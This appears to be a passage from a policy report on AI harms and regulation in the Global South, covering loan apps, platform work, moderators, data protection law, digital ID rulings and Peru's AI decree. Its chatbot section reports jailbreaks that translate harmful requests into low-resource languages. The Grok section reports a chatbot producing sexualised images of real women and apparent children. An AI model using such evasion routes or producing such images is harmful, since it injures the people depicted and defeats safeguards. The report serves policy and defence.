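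None of these numbers measures how much harm remains. In March 2026, Indian members of parliament asked how much money illegal apps had extorted and how many cases the police had registered each year. The Ministry of Finance gave no figures in its reply, *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026), and noted that policing belongs to the states. Outlook Money warns that people can still get unregulated apps from unofficial sources. A licence does not guarantee fair terms either. The Moneylife Foundation, which advises Indian borrowers, has seen effective costs of several hundred per cent a year within the regulated system.

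### Testing the apps that regulators approved

Akanji and colleagues checked 435 Android loan apps from five countries. Of these, 342 were approved, and the rest had been removed from official registers or were on a watchlist. An Android app must declare in a file called its manifest which parts of the phone it may ask to use. The researchers compared these declarations with each country's outright bans and with Google's policy for loan apps.

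| Country | Approved apps | Break national rules | Break Google's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Kenya | 33 | 13 | 15 |
| Nigeria | 191 | 92 | 69 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Philippines | 56 | 27 | 28 |

Indonesia's count is zero because its law requires consent but bans no type of access outright. In Nigeria, 26 approved apps broke the national rules but not Google's, 23 of them by asking for the call log, which Google allows. A call log shows a debt collector whom the borrower speaks to most often, so it can be more useful for shaming her than the contact list. If every country and Google adopted one another's bans, 251 of the 342 approved apps would break the combined rules.

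A declaration proves that an app can ask for the data, but it doesn't prove that the app misuses them. This matters most in Kenya, where the ban concerns using contacts to collect debts. The researchers therefore also ran some of the apps on a phone and found 37 that sent sensitive data as soon as they opened, before the user had registered. They did not take out loans, so they would have missed anything an app collected later.

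After the researchers reported their results, Google removed 93 of the apps. The measure with the best record is for the regulator to check every licensed app's manifest, repeat the check after updates, and report violations to the app store. This costs little and doesn't require the lender's cooperation. Language models turned each country's regulations into a list of forbidden permissions in under two minutes, including the time experts took to review it. Making the list by hand had taken the experts several hours per country.

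The body that licenses a loan app has the most power over it. This is usually the central bank, but in Nigeria it is the consumer agency. The data protection authority can act for the borrower's contacts, who are not customers. Both should look closely at an app that asks for contacts or call logs when first opened, names no licensed lender, or pays out less than the loan amount it records.

### The case for digital credit

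A regulator could end the abuse by closing every loan app, but some borrowers would lose useful credit. Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack studied M-Shwari, a Kenyan bank product that lends through mobile money. They compared otherwise similar people whose credit scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a loan. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to give up spending on things like food, medicine or school after a shock. In Nigeria, Björkegren and colleagues had a lender approve some applicants at random. They found that access to loans improved people's sense of well-being, but detected no significant effect on people's finances.

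These studies support small, quick loans, but they don't show that a lender needs a list of the borrower's relatives. A lender can score people on mobile money records and past repayments instead. Loans can also be too quick. Using a Mexican online lender's records, the economists Alfredo Burlando, Michael Kuhn and Silvia Prina estimated that doubling the wait for the money from about 10 hours to 20 reduced defaults by 21%. A short delay or a right to cancel therefore seems worth having, except perhaps in emergencies.

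### Work that software assigns and pays for

On a delivery or transport platform, software offers each job to a worker, sets the fee, and records her speed and the customer's rating. It may use this record to decide who gets the next job. It can also suspend her account, in effect dismissing her, which platforms call deactivation. A rider who refuses badly paid jobs may be offered fewer jobs without knowing whether the cause is her ranking or low demand.

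Pay can look adequate or very low depending on which hours count. Suppose a rider is logged in for 10 hours, spends five of them on deliveries, earns US$15 and pays US$5 for fuel. After fuel, she makes US$2 per hour of delivery but only US$1 per hour logged in. If the legal minimum is US$2 per hour and covers only delivery time, the platform complies with the law even though she earns half that rate over the full 10 hours. A labour inspector should therefore ask for logged-in hours, deliveries, payments and costs for a sample of workers.

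Even a low error rate in deactivation can also affect many people. If a platform asks 50,000 drivers for a daily selfie to confirm their identity, and the software wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, 50 drivers a day cannot work. A driver who stands to lose a day's income because of bad lighting needs to be able to call someone that morning, because a form that promises a reply within a month is too slow.

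Adams and colleagues found AI-related labour protections in 39 of the 135 countries in their index, while 72 had frameworks for retraining workers. The labour protections existed in 78% of the European countries, 13% of those in the Global South, 5% of those in Africa and none in the Caribbean. Only Mexico, Singapore, Uruguay and Chile specifically protected platform workers' right to organise and bargain over AI-related changes.

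Uruguay's Law 20.396 of 2025 provides some of the clearest binding protections for platform workers. It covers people who deliver goods or carry passengers through digital platforms and gives them minimum pay, limits on working time, accident cover and access to social security. Companies must disclose their use of automated monitoring and decision-making, along with the main factors behind the decisions. They may not discriminate through their algorithms. Workers can demand a written explanation of any automated decision that affects their working conditions, including suspension or termination.

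The law also gives self-employed platform workers the right to form unions and bargain collectively, which answers the companies' usual defence that riders are independent contractors whom labour law does not cover. Collective bargaining may be more useful than the explanations, because a rider who learns that her rating was too low can do little about it alone, while a union can compare hundreds of cases and negotiate a different rule. Mexico also requires platforms to explain how customer ratings and other factors affect the pace and assignment of work.

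It is too early to know how far the Uruguayan law has raised incomes or reduced unfair suspensions, and Adams and colleagues describe its provisions, not compliance with them. The law is still a good model for a country with a working labour inspectorate. Elsewhere, a labour ministry could start with only two requirements, written reasons and a quick human review, because workers will report breaches themselves. Warning signs include suspensions without a stated reason, support that offers only automated replies, and pay statements that omit waiting time.

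### The people who train and clean up AI

Other workers help build and run AI systems. Data labellers mark up images and text so that models can learn from them, and content moderators review reported posts and decide what to remove. Many work for contractors that technology companies hire, or as online freelancers. Adams and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate of between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers of all kinds. The wide range shows how little governments know about them.

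The most important legal test has come from Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. He alleged exploitation, inadequate mental health care and dismissal for trying to organise a union. Time magazine had reported that some moderators there took home as little as US$1.50 an hour. When Sama stopped doing moderation work in 2023, more than 180 moderators also sued Meta, Sama and the new contractor, Majorel. They said that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama. The companies denied wrongdoing.

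Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that neither resided nor traded in Kenya. The employment court disagreed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals. The rulings allowed the workers to sue Meta in Kenya but did not decide whether it was liable. They are still valuable because a company that can be sued where its moderators work cannot shift all the legal risk to a contractor.

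In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports on 144 of their clients. A Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, which he judged severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. The 144 were volunteers among people suing their employers, so the figure is not a rate for all moderators.

Employment courts and labour inspectors have more power here than an AI regulator would, because the contractor has an office, a payroll and workers in the country. Suing the client along with the contractor has worked best so far. An inspector should be suspicious if workers are forbidden to tell a doctor what they have seen, if targets allow only seconds for each violent video, or if a new contractor rejects everyone who worked for the old one. But the courts are slow, and the client can move the work to another country, so neighbouring governments have reason to agree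 on minimum conditions.

### Chatbots in languages their makers test less

A chatbot can harm someone by giving a wrong answer about medicine or by helping another person attack them. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they have much more text and more testers in English than in Yoruba or Telugu. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. It complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. Trying each request in several rarely supported languages raised the success rate to 79%. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since then, so these figures don't describe its current models.

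More recent tests still find differences between languages. In 2025, safety institutes and other bodies from Kenya, Singapore, several other rich countries and the EU tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They used over 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. How well the safeguards held up varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI model that graded the answers varied too, so a company can't rely on one model alone to grade another's answers in a language where both are weak.

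Singapore also had people from nine Asian countries attack several models in ten languages, including Hindi and Tamil. Adams and colleagues report that more attacks succeeded in regional languages than in English. This compares the number of successful attacks, which is weaker evidence than a success rate because testers may have made more attempts in their own languages.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, directly compares accuracy across languages, using a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

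| Language | GPT-5 with extended reasoning | Faster GPT-5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 91% | 88% |
| Hindi | 90% | 86% |
| Bengali | 89% | 85% |
| Swahili | 88% | 82% |
| Yoruba | 81% | 66% |

The gap had nearly closed for Hindi and Bengali, which have hundreds of millions of speakers. In Yoruba, the faster model got 34% of answers wrong, nearly three times its error rate in Spanish. Poor users and clinics with small budgets are more likely to get a fast, cheap model than the best one. Newer models probably do better, but the exam does not measure safety, understanding of speech or knowledge of local conditions, and it omits hundreds of African languages.

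Social networks face the same difficulty when they use AI to moderate posts. The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that such systems perform poorly in African languages and local contexts. A weak system can leave up a threat and delete a harmless post, so a regulator can learn little from the number of removals.

Governments have mostly responded by encouraging developers to support local languages. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity in 47 countries, but few required developers to train or adapt their systems for those languages. There is not yet convincing evidence that any legal measure works. Testing by native speakers does at least find the failures, and the authority responsible for the service can demand it, such as the health ministry for a medical chatbot or the financial regulator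 for a bank's chatbot. That authority should be suspicious of any supplier that reports only English results, or a single average for "50 languages".

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to users on the social network X. From late December 2025, people posted photographs of women and asked Grok to undress them, which it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

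Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse, which the regulator considered inadequate, since an image is already public by the time someone reports it. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January, making Indonesia the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed a day later. Neither country needed an AI law, because both already had powers over online services that carry prohibited content.

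On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its 12-day block on 23 January, after X introduced further safeguards. Indonesia lifted its 22-day block on 1 February, on condition that X kept its commitments. Users could easily evade the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, but the blocks still put pressure on the company.

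How much of the change they caused is uncertain, because British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations by 14 January. The change was also incomplete. In mid-January, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain asked Grok to alter photographs of colleagues, telling it that the colleagues had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. These tests do not show how Grok would have responded to a user in Jakarta, where X may have applied different limits.

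A temporary block with published conditions for lifting it still has the best record against a foreign image generator. The communications regulator can impose one within days, and officials can spot warning signs such as a "nudify" feature or a flood of similar images without a technical audit. But governments can use the same power to silence critics, so the order should name the unlawful function, block only the service that provides it, and expire unless a court renews it. Before lifting the block, officials should test the function themselves from a local connection, using pictures of adults who have consented.

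## Using the laws a country already has

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok under laws they already had. Other governments may also have laws they can use, including some written long before algorithms were a concern. In 2025 a Kenyan judge ruled against the companies behind an iris scanner partly because they lacked type approval, which a 2010 regulation requires for imported communications equipment. Passing a new statute usually takes years, so it makes sense to check first how existing ones can be used.

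### Mapping harms to laws

The mapping should start from real cases rather than a list of statutes. For each harm, an official records what happened to one person, which legal duty the ministry or company breached, who can order a remedy, and what might prevent it. An ombudsman who can only recommend a correction is less useful than a court or regulator that can order one. The table gives a starting point, though the details differ by country.

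| Harm | Law that may reach it | Body that can act | Likely hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry refuses a grant without a usable reason | Administrative justice; constitutional right to social security | High court, ombudsman | The court may send the case back to the same system |
| A database links an applicant to someone else's car | Data protection: accuracy and correction | Data protection authority | The ministry corrects the record but not the refusal |
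| A formula overcharges poor households although their data is correct | Constitutional equality; administrative justice | High court, human rights commission | Poverty may not be a protected ground |
| Police scan the faces of a crowd | Constitutional privacy; criminal procedure | Constitutional or high court | Security exemption; the people scanned do not know |
| A loan app writes to a borrower's relatives | Credit, consumer and data protection law | Central bank, consumer agency | The lender is abroad and has no licence |
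| A platform suspends a rider without a reason | Labour law | Labour court, labour inspectorate | The law treats the rider as self-employed |
| A credit model rejects more women than men | Equality and credit law | Equality commission, central bank | Only the lender has the figures |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | Consumer protection; health law | Health regulator, consumer agency | Free software may not count as a product or service |
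| A satellite map leaves a poor district out of an aid programme | Constitutional equality; administrative justice | High court, state auditor | No personal data, so data protection law does not apply |

Once the table is complete, someone should send a real complaint through each route to see whether anyone answers. Where several laws apply, complainants should choose the one that offers the remedy they need. A data protection authority can order a ministry to correct a wrong record, but often only a court can set aside a refusal based on that record.

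In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria, South Africa, ruled for two civil society groups that had challenged the rules of the Social Relief of Distress grant, for which Mtshali applied. It found that online-only applications and automated bank checks unlawfully excluded people entitled to the money. The government appealed, which delayed any benefit to applicants.

### What a right concerning automated decisions contains

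Many data protection laws include a right that specifically covers decisions made by computer. In its full form, the right lets a person know that a computer made the decision (notice), have an official review it (human review), and argue against it with evidence (contest). Most of these laws take Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as their model. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the article's main rule into four conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based on automated data processing, it must be based solely on that processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. In some circumstances the organisation must also give "meaningful information" about the system's logic.

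The word "solely" weakens the rule most. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgment, and that such systems appear to escape the rule. If an official signs 300 computer-generated refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the file, but the ministry can say that a human decided. In Telangana, officials who agreed with the computer did not have to write anything.

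Courts can narrow this gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The ruling doesn't bind judges in other regions, though some of them read European cases. Legislators can avoid the problem by copying the wording of Colombia's 2025 directive, which covers systems that assist a human decision-maker as well as those that replace one.

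### Ethiopia's Proclamation 1321/2024

Ethiopia's parliament adopted the country's first general data protection law on 4 April 2024. It applies to ministries and regional governments as well as companies. *Personal Data Protection under the Ethiopian Regime*, a summary by the law firm Mehrteab & Getu Advocates, lists a right, closely modelled on the European one, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

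Suppose a woman in Addis Ababa applies for food aid, and a formula turns her down because another agency's records wrongly show that she owns a house. Her case under the Proclamation would go roughly as follows:

1. She asks how the ministry got the housing record. The law exempts exchanges of information between government agencies on a "need-to-know basis", so she probably cannot challenge the transfer.
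2. She invokes the right against automated decisions. If a district official signed the list of refusals, the ministry can reply that the decision was not solely automated.
3. She asks how the formula works. The law firm's summary mentions no specific duty to explain this, so she would have to rely on the general duty to process data transparently.
4. She demands that the ministry correct the record. It must do so free of charge and without excessive delay, whether a person or a computer made the decision. This is her best argument.
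5. If the ministry refuses, she has 21 days to complain to the regulator, which then has 21 days to decide. That is quick on paper, but if nobody tells her about the refusal, she may miss the deadline.

Lawyers describe the right differently. Ashenafi (2026), in *Ethiopian Personal Data Protection Law (Proclamation 1321/2024)*, writes that automated credit scoring must include meaningful human oversight and that applicants must be able to contest the result and obtain human review. Ethio Eyewitness' *The long awaited Personal Data Protection Proclamation enacted* (2024) mentions only a right to object to automated decision-making, which leaves applicants to find out about the system and complain. Until the regulator or a court settles the question, a ministry can choose the reading it prefers.

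Ethio Eyewitness also lists exceptions for national security, defence and public security, and for objectives of public interest, including "an economic or financial interest of the State". If the economic exception is taken literally, a ministry could invoke it whenever it cuts the cost of a benefit.

It is also unclear how far the law covers foreign suppliers. According to Mehrteab & Getu Advocates, it applies to organisations that are established in Ethiopia or use equipment there. Ashenafi believes that it applies to any foreign company processing the data of Ethiopian residents. The difference could determine whether the law covers a loan app with no Ethiopian office and all its servers abroad, unless the regulator treats the borrower's phone as equipment in Ethiopia.

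An early draft of the law provided for an independent data protection commission. Parliament instead chose the Ethiopian Communications Authority, the telecoms regulator. The prime minister appoints its director general and board. In *Follies of Ethiopia's Data Protection Legislation*, the legal scholar Yilma (2025) considers the authority unlikely to provide effective remedies or to protect people reliably against public bodies. This is a forecast, not a finding from complaints, but a regulator that answers to the prime minister has an obvious reason to be lenient with ministries.

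The penalties won't make up for a timid regulator. Anyone who ignores the right against automated decisions faces three to five years in prison, a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 birr (under US$1,000), or both. In serious cases a company can lose up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but this penalty can't deter a ministry, which has no turnover. The birr fine is trivial for a public body, and prosecutors will probably rarely try to imprison an official over a benefits formula.

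The impact assessment may be the duty most useful to a small regulator. The Proclamation requires one before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, even if a human signs every decision. In Ashenafi's example, a lender that scores people by their phone use must assess the risk of discrimination before it launches its app.

### Kenya, Brazil and India compared

Kenya's 2019 Act and Brazil's 2018 law also give people rights only over decisions that are fully automated, and so does Nigeria's Act, according to Mondaq. India's 2023 Act has no right concerning automated decisions.

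| | Ethiopia | Kenya | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a specific right | Solely automated, with legal or significant effects | Solely automated, with legal or significant effects | Solely automated, affecting the person's interests, including credit profiles | None |
| What the person can demand | Not to be subject to the decision; human review on one reading | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated | Review, but not necessarily by a human | Correction of some data |
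| Explanation | General transparency duty | Meaningful information about the logic | Criteria and procedures, except trade secrets | No duty to explain a decision |
| Main exemption for the state | Exchanges between agencies; broad public interest | National security and public interest | Public security, defence and criminal investigation | Any agency that the government exempts on grounds such as security or public order |

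Kenya's version is the strongest of the four for a refused applicant, because the organisation has to tell her in writing that the decision was automated. In Brazil, legislators tried in 2019 to guarantee review by a human, but the president vetoed the guarantee, so a company may use another program to review the decision. Brazil does handle trade secrecy well, because the data protection authority may audit a system for discrimination if the company refuses to explain its criteria on that ground.

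In India, most of the Act does not yet apply. The government issued the rules and set up the Data Protection Board in November 2025, but most duties are due to begin only in May 2027. As of December 2026, a family that loses its ration card therefore cannot use the Act to challenge the decision.

When the duties begin, organisations will have to make sure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. This rule does not contain the word "solely" and could have helped Bismillah Bee, whom Telangana's system confused with the family of a car owner. But the right to demand corrections covers only data that people gave with their consent or volunteered, and ministries may process benefits data without consent, so Bee would probably have had to persuade the Board to enforce the accuracy duty.

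One part of the Act, in force since November 2025, amended India's freedom of information law to make it easier for officials to withhold personal information. Village groups use lists of beneficiaries to find people missing from a programme, so the change may make some wrongful exclusions harder to discover.

### The Huduma Namba ruling

Kenya's courts have done more than most to use a data protection law to limit the state. In 2018 parliament created a national identity register, and in March 2019 officials began collecting personal and biometric data across the country. The Data Protection Act came into force that November. A year later the government announced that it would issue a card, the Huduma Card, from the register.

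The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai asked the High Court to stop the rollout because the government had not carried out an impact assessment. The main dispute in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021) was whether the Act applied to data that officials had collected before it came into force. Judge Jairus Ngaah decided it did, because the constitution already protected privacy and the Act only gave effect to that right. On 14 October 2021 he quashed the rollout and ordered the government to do an assessment first.

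By then, the government had spent 10 billion shillings (about US$90 million) and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The Court of Appeal refused to suspend the orders, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

Ghai's own claim failed because the judge held that a person whose data is at stake must first complain to the Data Commissioner or ask the court for an exemption. The Katiba Institute could sue directly because the complaints procedure is open only to people whose data is at stake, which excludes an institute. A Kenyan who wants to challenge a system therefore does better to find an organisation willing to sue, or to complain to the Commissioner before going to court.

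The government later replaced Huduma Namba with a similar scheme called Maisha Namba. In December 2023, the High Court halted it because it also lacked an assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The court lifted that order in February 2024. Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time* reports another halt that summer, in a case brought by Haki na Sheria and other groups. That halt ended in August. The number of cards had reached 1.7 million by July 2026, according to Diarra (2026) in *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*.

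### The Worldcoin ruling

Worldcoin scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and gave them cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings (US$50). CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of its launch. Kenya's data protection authority had told the companies in June 2022 to restrict their data processing, but they carried on.

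The Katiba Institute and other organisations sued in August 2023. The High Court of Kenya decided the case, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, on 5 May 2025. Judge Roselyne Aburili found that the companies had made no proper impact assessment and had no valid consent. People could not choose freely when the payment depended on the scan, and local operators sometimes accepted the terms on their behalf. She also found that the companies had sent the data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions. She barred them from collecting more data in this way and gave them seven days to delete what they had, under the authority's supervision.

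Two of the judge's procedural rulings may be more useful against other foreign suppliers than her ruling on consent. The companies objected that nobody had served the court papers on them abroad. The judge replied that their Kenyan agents had accepted the papers and that their Nairobi lawyers had argued the whole case without protest. She also held that courts can issue judicial review orders, which normally apply to public bodies, against private companies that violate constitutional rights.

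According to RegTech Africa, the data protection authority later said the companies had fully erased the iris scans and related identifiers from 2023. The Katiba Institute welcomed this as a big step in carrying out the judgment. But the case had taken 20 months, the orders included no compensation for the people scanned, and each side had to pay its own costs.

### Proportionality in Jamaica and India

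A law can also fail because it restricts people's rights more than its purpose justifies. Courts usually test this by asking whether the measure has an important aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

Jamaica's 2017 identification law required residents to register biometric and other personal details, made refusal a crime, and would have required people to use the resulting number when dealing with public bodies. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, challenged the law, and on 12 April 2019 three Supreme Court judges unanimously struck down all of it. They found that giving people reliable identification was a reasonable aim, but that the state had not shown it needed to compel everyone to register or collect so much information. The government did not appeal, and in 2021 parliament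 passed a new law that made registration voluntary.

India's Supreme Court had applied a similar test to Aadhaar on 26 September 2018, with a more mixed result. By four votes to one, the judges let the state require an Aadhaar number for subsidies and welfare benefits. They stopped private companies from demanding it and struck down rules requiring people to link it to bank accounts and mobile phones. They also ruled that schools could not make it a condition of admission.

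On exclusion, the majority cited an authentication failure rate of 0.232% and reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would hurt the far larger number of people it worked for. If that rate applied to the roughly 800 million people entitled to subsidised food, nearly 1.9 million of them would be affected. Courts can miss this kind of harm when they apply the proportionality test, because it lets them weigh a severe loss for a small minority against a modest benefit for everyone else. The judges could have kept the system and still ordered every ration shop to accept another proof of identity on the same day.

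Parliament soon reversed part of the ruling. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and rules issued in January 2025 opened it to more private firms. A customer who needs a phone that day may not feel free to insist on using another document.

### What won, and who could bring the case

The missing impact assessment was the easiest of these arguments to prove. The Katiba Institute had to show only that the government had skipped the assessment, not that the Huduma Card had harmed anyone. A regulator can check for an assessment by sending one letter asking for it. Invalid consent is harder to prove because someone has to establish what people knew and whether they could refuse. A proportionality argument needs evidence about the alternatives and judges willing to second-guess parliament.

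Cases over a missing data protection impact assessment are the easiest to win but achieve the least. A ministry that loses can write the assessment and continue. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, the document must contain certain information, but the project can go ahead without a good result. An assessment is more useful if the ministry has to publish it, because outsiders can then object to a bad one. Kenyan human rights groups demanded publication for Maisha Namba, the country's digital ID system.

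Courts are also slow. The Huduma Card challenge took at most 11 months from announcement to judgment, and the Aadhaar case took nearly six years from the first petition in 2012. Judges can temporarily halt a system while a case is pending, as they did for Maisha Namba. But halting a benefits system may stop payments to people already receiving them, so it is safer to suspend only new refusals.

The lead claimants in the four rulings were a member of parliament, a retired Indian judge and Kenyan organisations with their own lawyers, rather than applicants who had been refused. This may explain why the rulings deal mainly with privacy, which affects everyone, and much less with hunger. Legal aid groups can bring cases for refused applicants if the law lets them sue on behalf of others, as Kenya's constitution does. Where the law does not, allowing such suits may help poor people more than creating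 a new right they have to enforce alone.

### Would enforcing present law be enough?

Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, writing in allAfrica, question whether Africa needs more digital laws while earlier ones remain largely unenforced. Many countries have passed data protection statutes but have not set up the authority to enforce them, or have underfunded it. Both scholars want AI legislation eventually, but they fear that laws passed now will not be put into practice. The index by Adams and colleagues gives this fear some support, since only 28 of 135 governments have built independent oversight bodies for AI.

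Existing law would cover many of the documented harms. Rules on accurate data and fair hearings address errors like those that denied Bee food and led to Ibarrola's arrest in Buenos Aires. Loan apps that shame borrowers, companies that buy iris scans and ministries that give no reasons for their decisions also breach legal duties in many countries. In these cases, a working complaints office would do more good than a new AI law, which would mostly repeat existing rules.

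Data protection law is harder to apply to Kenya's health premiums. The elderly couple in Murang'a did own a radio and a covered toilet, so there were no errors in their data to correct. The formula's bias against poor households appears only when someone compares thousands of its predictions with what families actually consume. Data protection law gives people rights over their own data, but it seldom gives them the right to know how a system treats a group, such as poor people, women or the residents of a district.

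Some systems use no personal data. When Togo used satellite images to identify the poorest districts, it ranked places, not people. A poor family in a district that looked richer in the images had no personal record to inspect and no individual decision to contest. People in a neighbourhood that gets more patrols because of a police map face the same difficulty.

Equality and administrative law can sometimes cover these harms because they apply to the effect of a decision, whatever data went into it. But the claimant normally has to produce some evidence of unequal treatment, and the ministry or company holds the figures that would show it. Existing law is therefore enough for most errors about individuals but not for most errors about groups. A government with little money can enforce existing duties now and limit its first new rule to what they lack. That rule would require tests of how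 often a system is wrong about each group, even if the system uses no personal data, and would give people a right to review even when an official has signed the decision.

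## Countries with AI laws and what those laws require

Peru, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador have general AI laws in force, but the detailed rules in the first four have applied only since early 2026. None of these laws clearly guarantees people both a test of how often a system is wrong about their group and the right to have a signed decision reviewed. Adams and colleagues' index scores predate the Vietnamese and Kazakh laws.

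The table shows the position in December 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Country | Instrument | In force | Binding | Regulator | Public bodies covered | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law 31814 and Decree 115-2025-PCM | January 2026; duties phased in until 2029 | Yes | Digital government secretariat, which cannot fine | Yes; national security largely exempt | Explanation and complaint |
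| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | March 2026; older systems have until 2027 | Yes | Ministry of Science and Technology | Yes; defence and security exempt | Compensation for damage |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence | January 2026 | Yes | Ministry of AI and Digital Development | Yes, with exceptions in other laws | Mainly through administrative law |
| Kyrgyzstan | Digital Code, AI chapter | February 2026 | Yes | Several state bodies | Yes | Mainly through data rights |
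| El Salvador | Decree 234 | March 2025; no implementing rules by June 2026 | Yes, but mostly promotional | National AI agency | Few duties | None |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI | 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Cyberspace Administration | Mostly not | Complaint to the company |
| Brazil | Bill PL 2338/2023 | No; in the Chamber in November 2026 | If passed | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | Yes | Explanation, challenge and human review |
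| Chile | Bill 16821-19 | No; pending in June 2026 | If passed | Data protection agency | Yes | Complaint to the agency |
| Nigeria | Digital economy and e-governance bill | No; before parliament in early 2026 | If passed | Information technology agency | Yes | Not settled |
| Morocco, Egypt | Government drafts | No | If passed | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Published November 2025 | No | None of their own | As guidance | None of their own |
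| Zimbabwe | National AI Charter | Cabinet approval November 2026 | No | None of its own | As guidance | None |

China has regulated algorithms for longer than the others, one technology at a time. Its 2022 rules require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns jobs. But the rules only cover companies that offer internet services, so they do little when a welfare office refuses someone benefits.

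The other laws can be compared by how they would treat a widow who applies for a cash grant. She is poor enough to qualify, but a score places her just above the cut-off, and an official signs the refusal. Data protection law would usually not help her, because her data contains no errors to correct and the decision was not "solely" automated.

### What Peru bans and what it restricts

Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 is short and mostly sets out principles for promoting AI. The detailed duties are in Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), the regulation that implements it. According to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a law firm's notice, the decree has been in force since 22 January 2026. It divides uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk and acceptable. The prohibited uses are:

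- manipulating people, including by exploiting their poverty
- lethal decisions without human supervision in civilian life
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or restricts rights disproportionately
- inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data
- rating people or groups in ways that lead to discriminatory or disproportionate results and violate their rights
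- real-time biometric identification to categorise people in public places, with exceptions
- predicting from someone's profile or personality that they will commit a crime

The ban on discriminatory rating could help the widow most, because it applies whatever data the system uses and protects groups as well as individuals. If the scoring system rejected poor families in her district far more often than equally poor families elsewhere, she could argue that the ban prohibits its use, but she would need figures that only the ministry has.

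The ban on biometric identification is weaker. Police may use the technology in preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, from murder and kidnapping to extortion and illegal mining. CELE's *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), an analysis by a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, objects that the decree requires neither a judge's approval nor independent supervision. It also warns that police could identify people at protests. The warning seems justified, because the list includes crimes against public administration, which in Peru's penal code include resisting an official, a common charge after demonstrations. CELE also points out that Peru does not expressly ban building face databases from images on the internet, as Clearview did.

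High-risk uses are allowed under certain conditions. They include deciding who gets into a social programme, in what order, and when their support ends, as well as "household targeting", the official term for ranking families by poverty. Credit scoring is also high-risk unless it is used to detect fraud. High-risk uses also include decisions about hiring, dismissal, working conditions and access to health care, and some assessments of schoolchildren.

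| Duty for a high-risk system | Public body | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people beforehand what the system does | Yes | Yes |
| Explain results that affect human rights | Yes | Yes |
| Have trained staff who can stop or overrule it | Yes, for decisions with a significant impact | Yes, for decisions with a significant impact |
| Assess its impact before use | Yes | Voluntary |
| Audit it for security flaws and bias | Yes, before launch and during use | No specific duty |
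| Publish the source code | Yes, if public money paid for it | No |
| Keep a record of its data and logic | No identical duty | Yes |

CELE criticises the transparency duties for falling mainly on private companies. The decree's text does not support this, because its definitions of an AI "developer" and "implementer" include public bodies, and it sets deadlines for those bodies to comply with the same article. Private lenders have the easier terms, since a bank may score borrowers without an impact assessment. The decree offers official recognition to companies that choose to do one.

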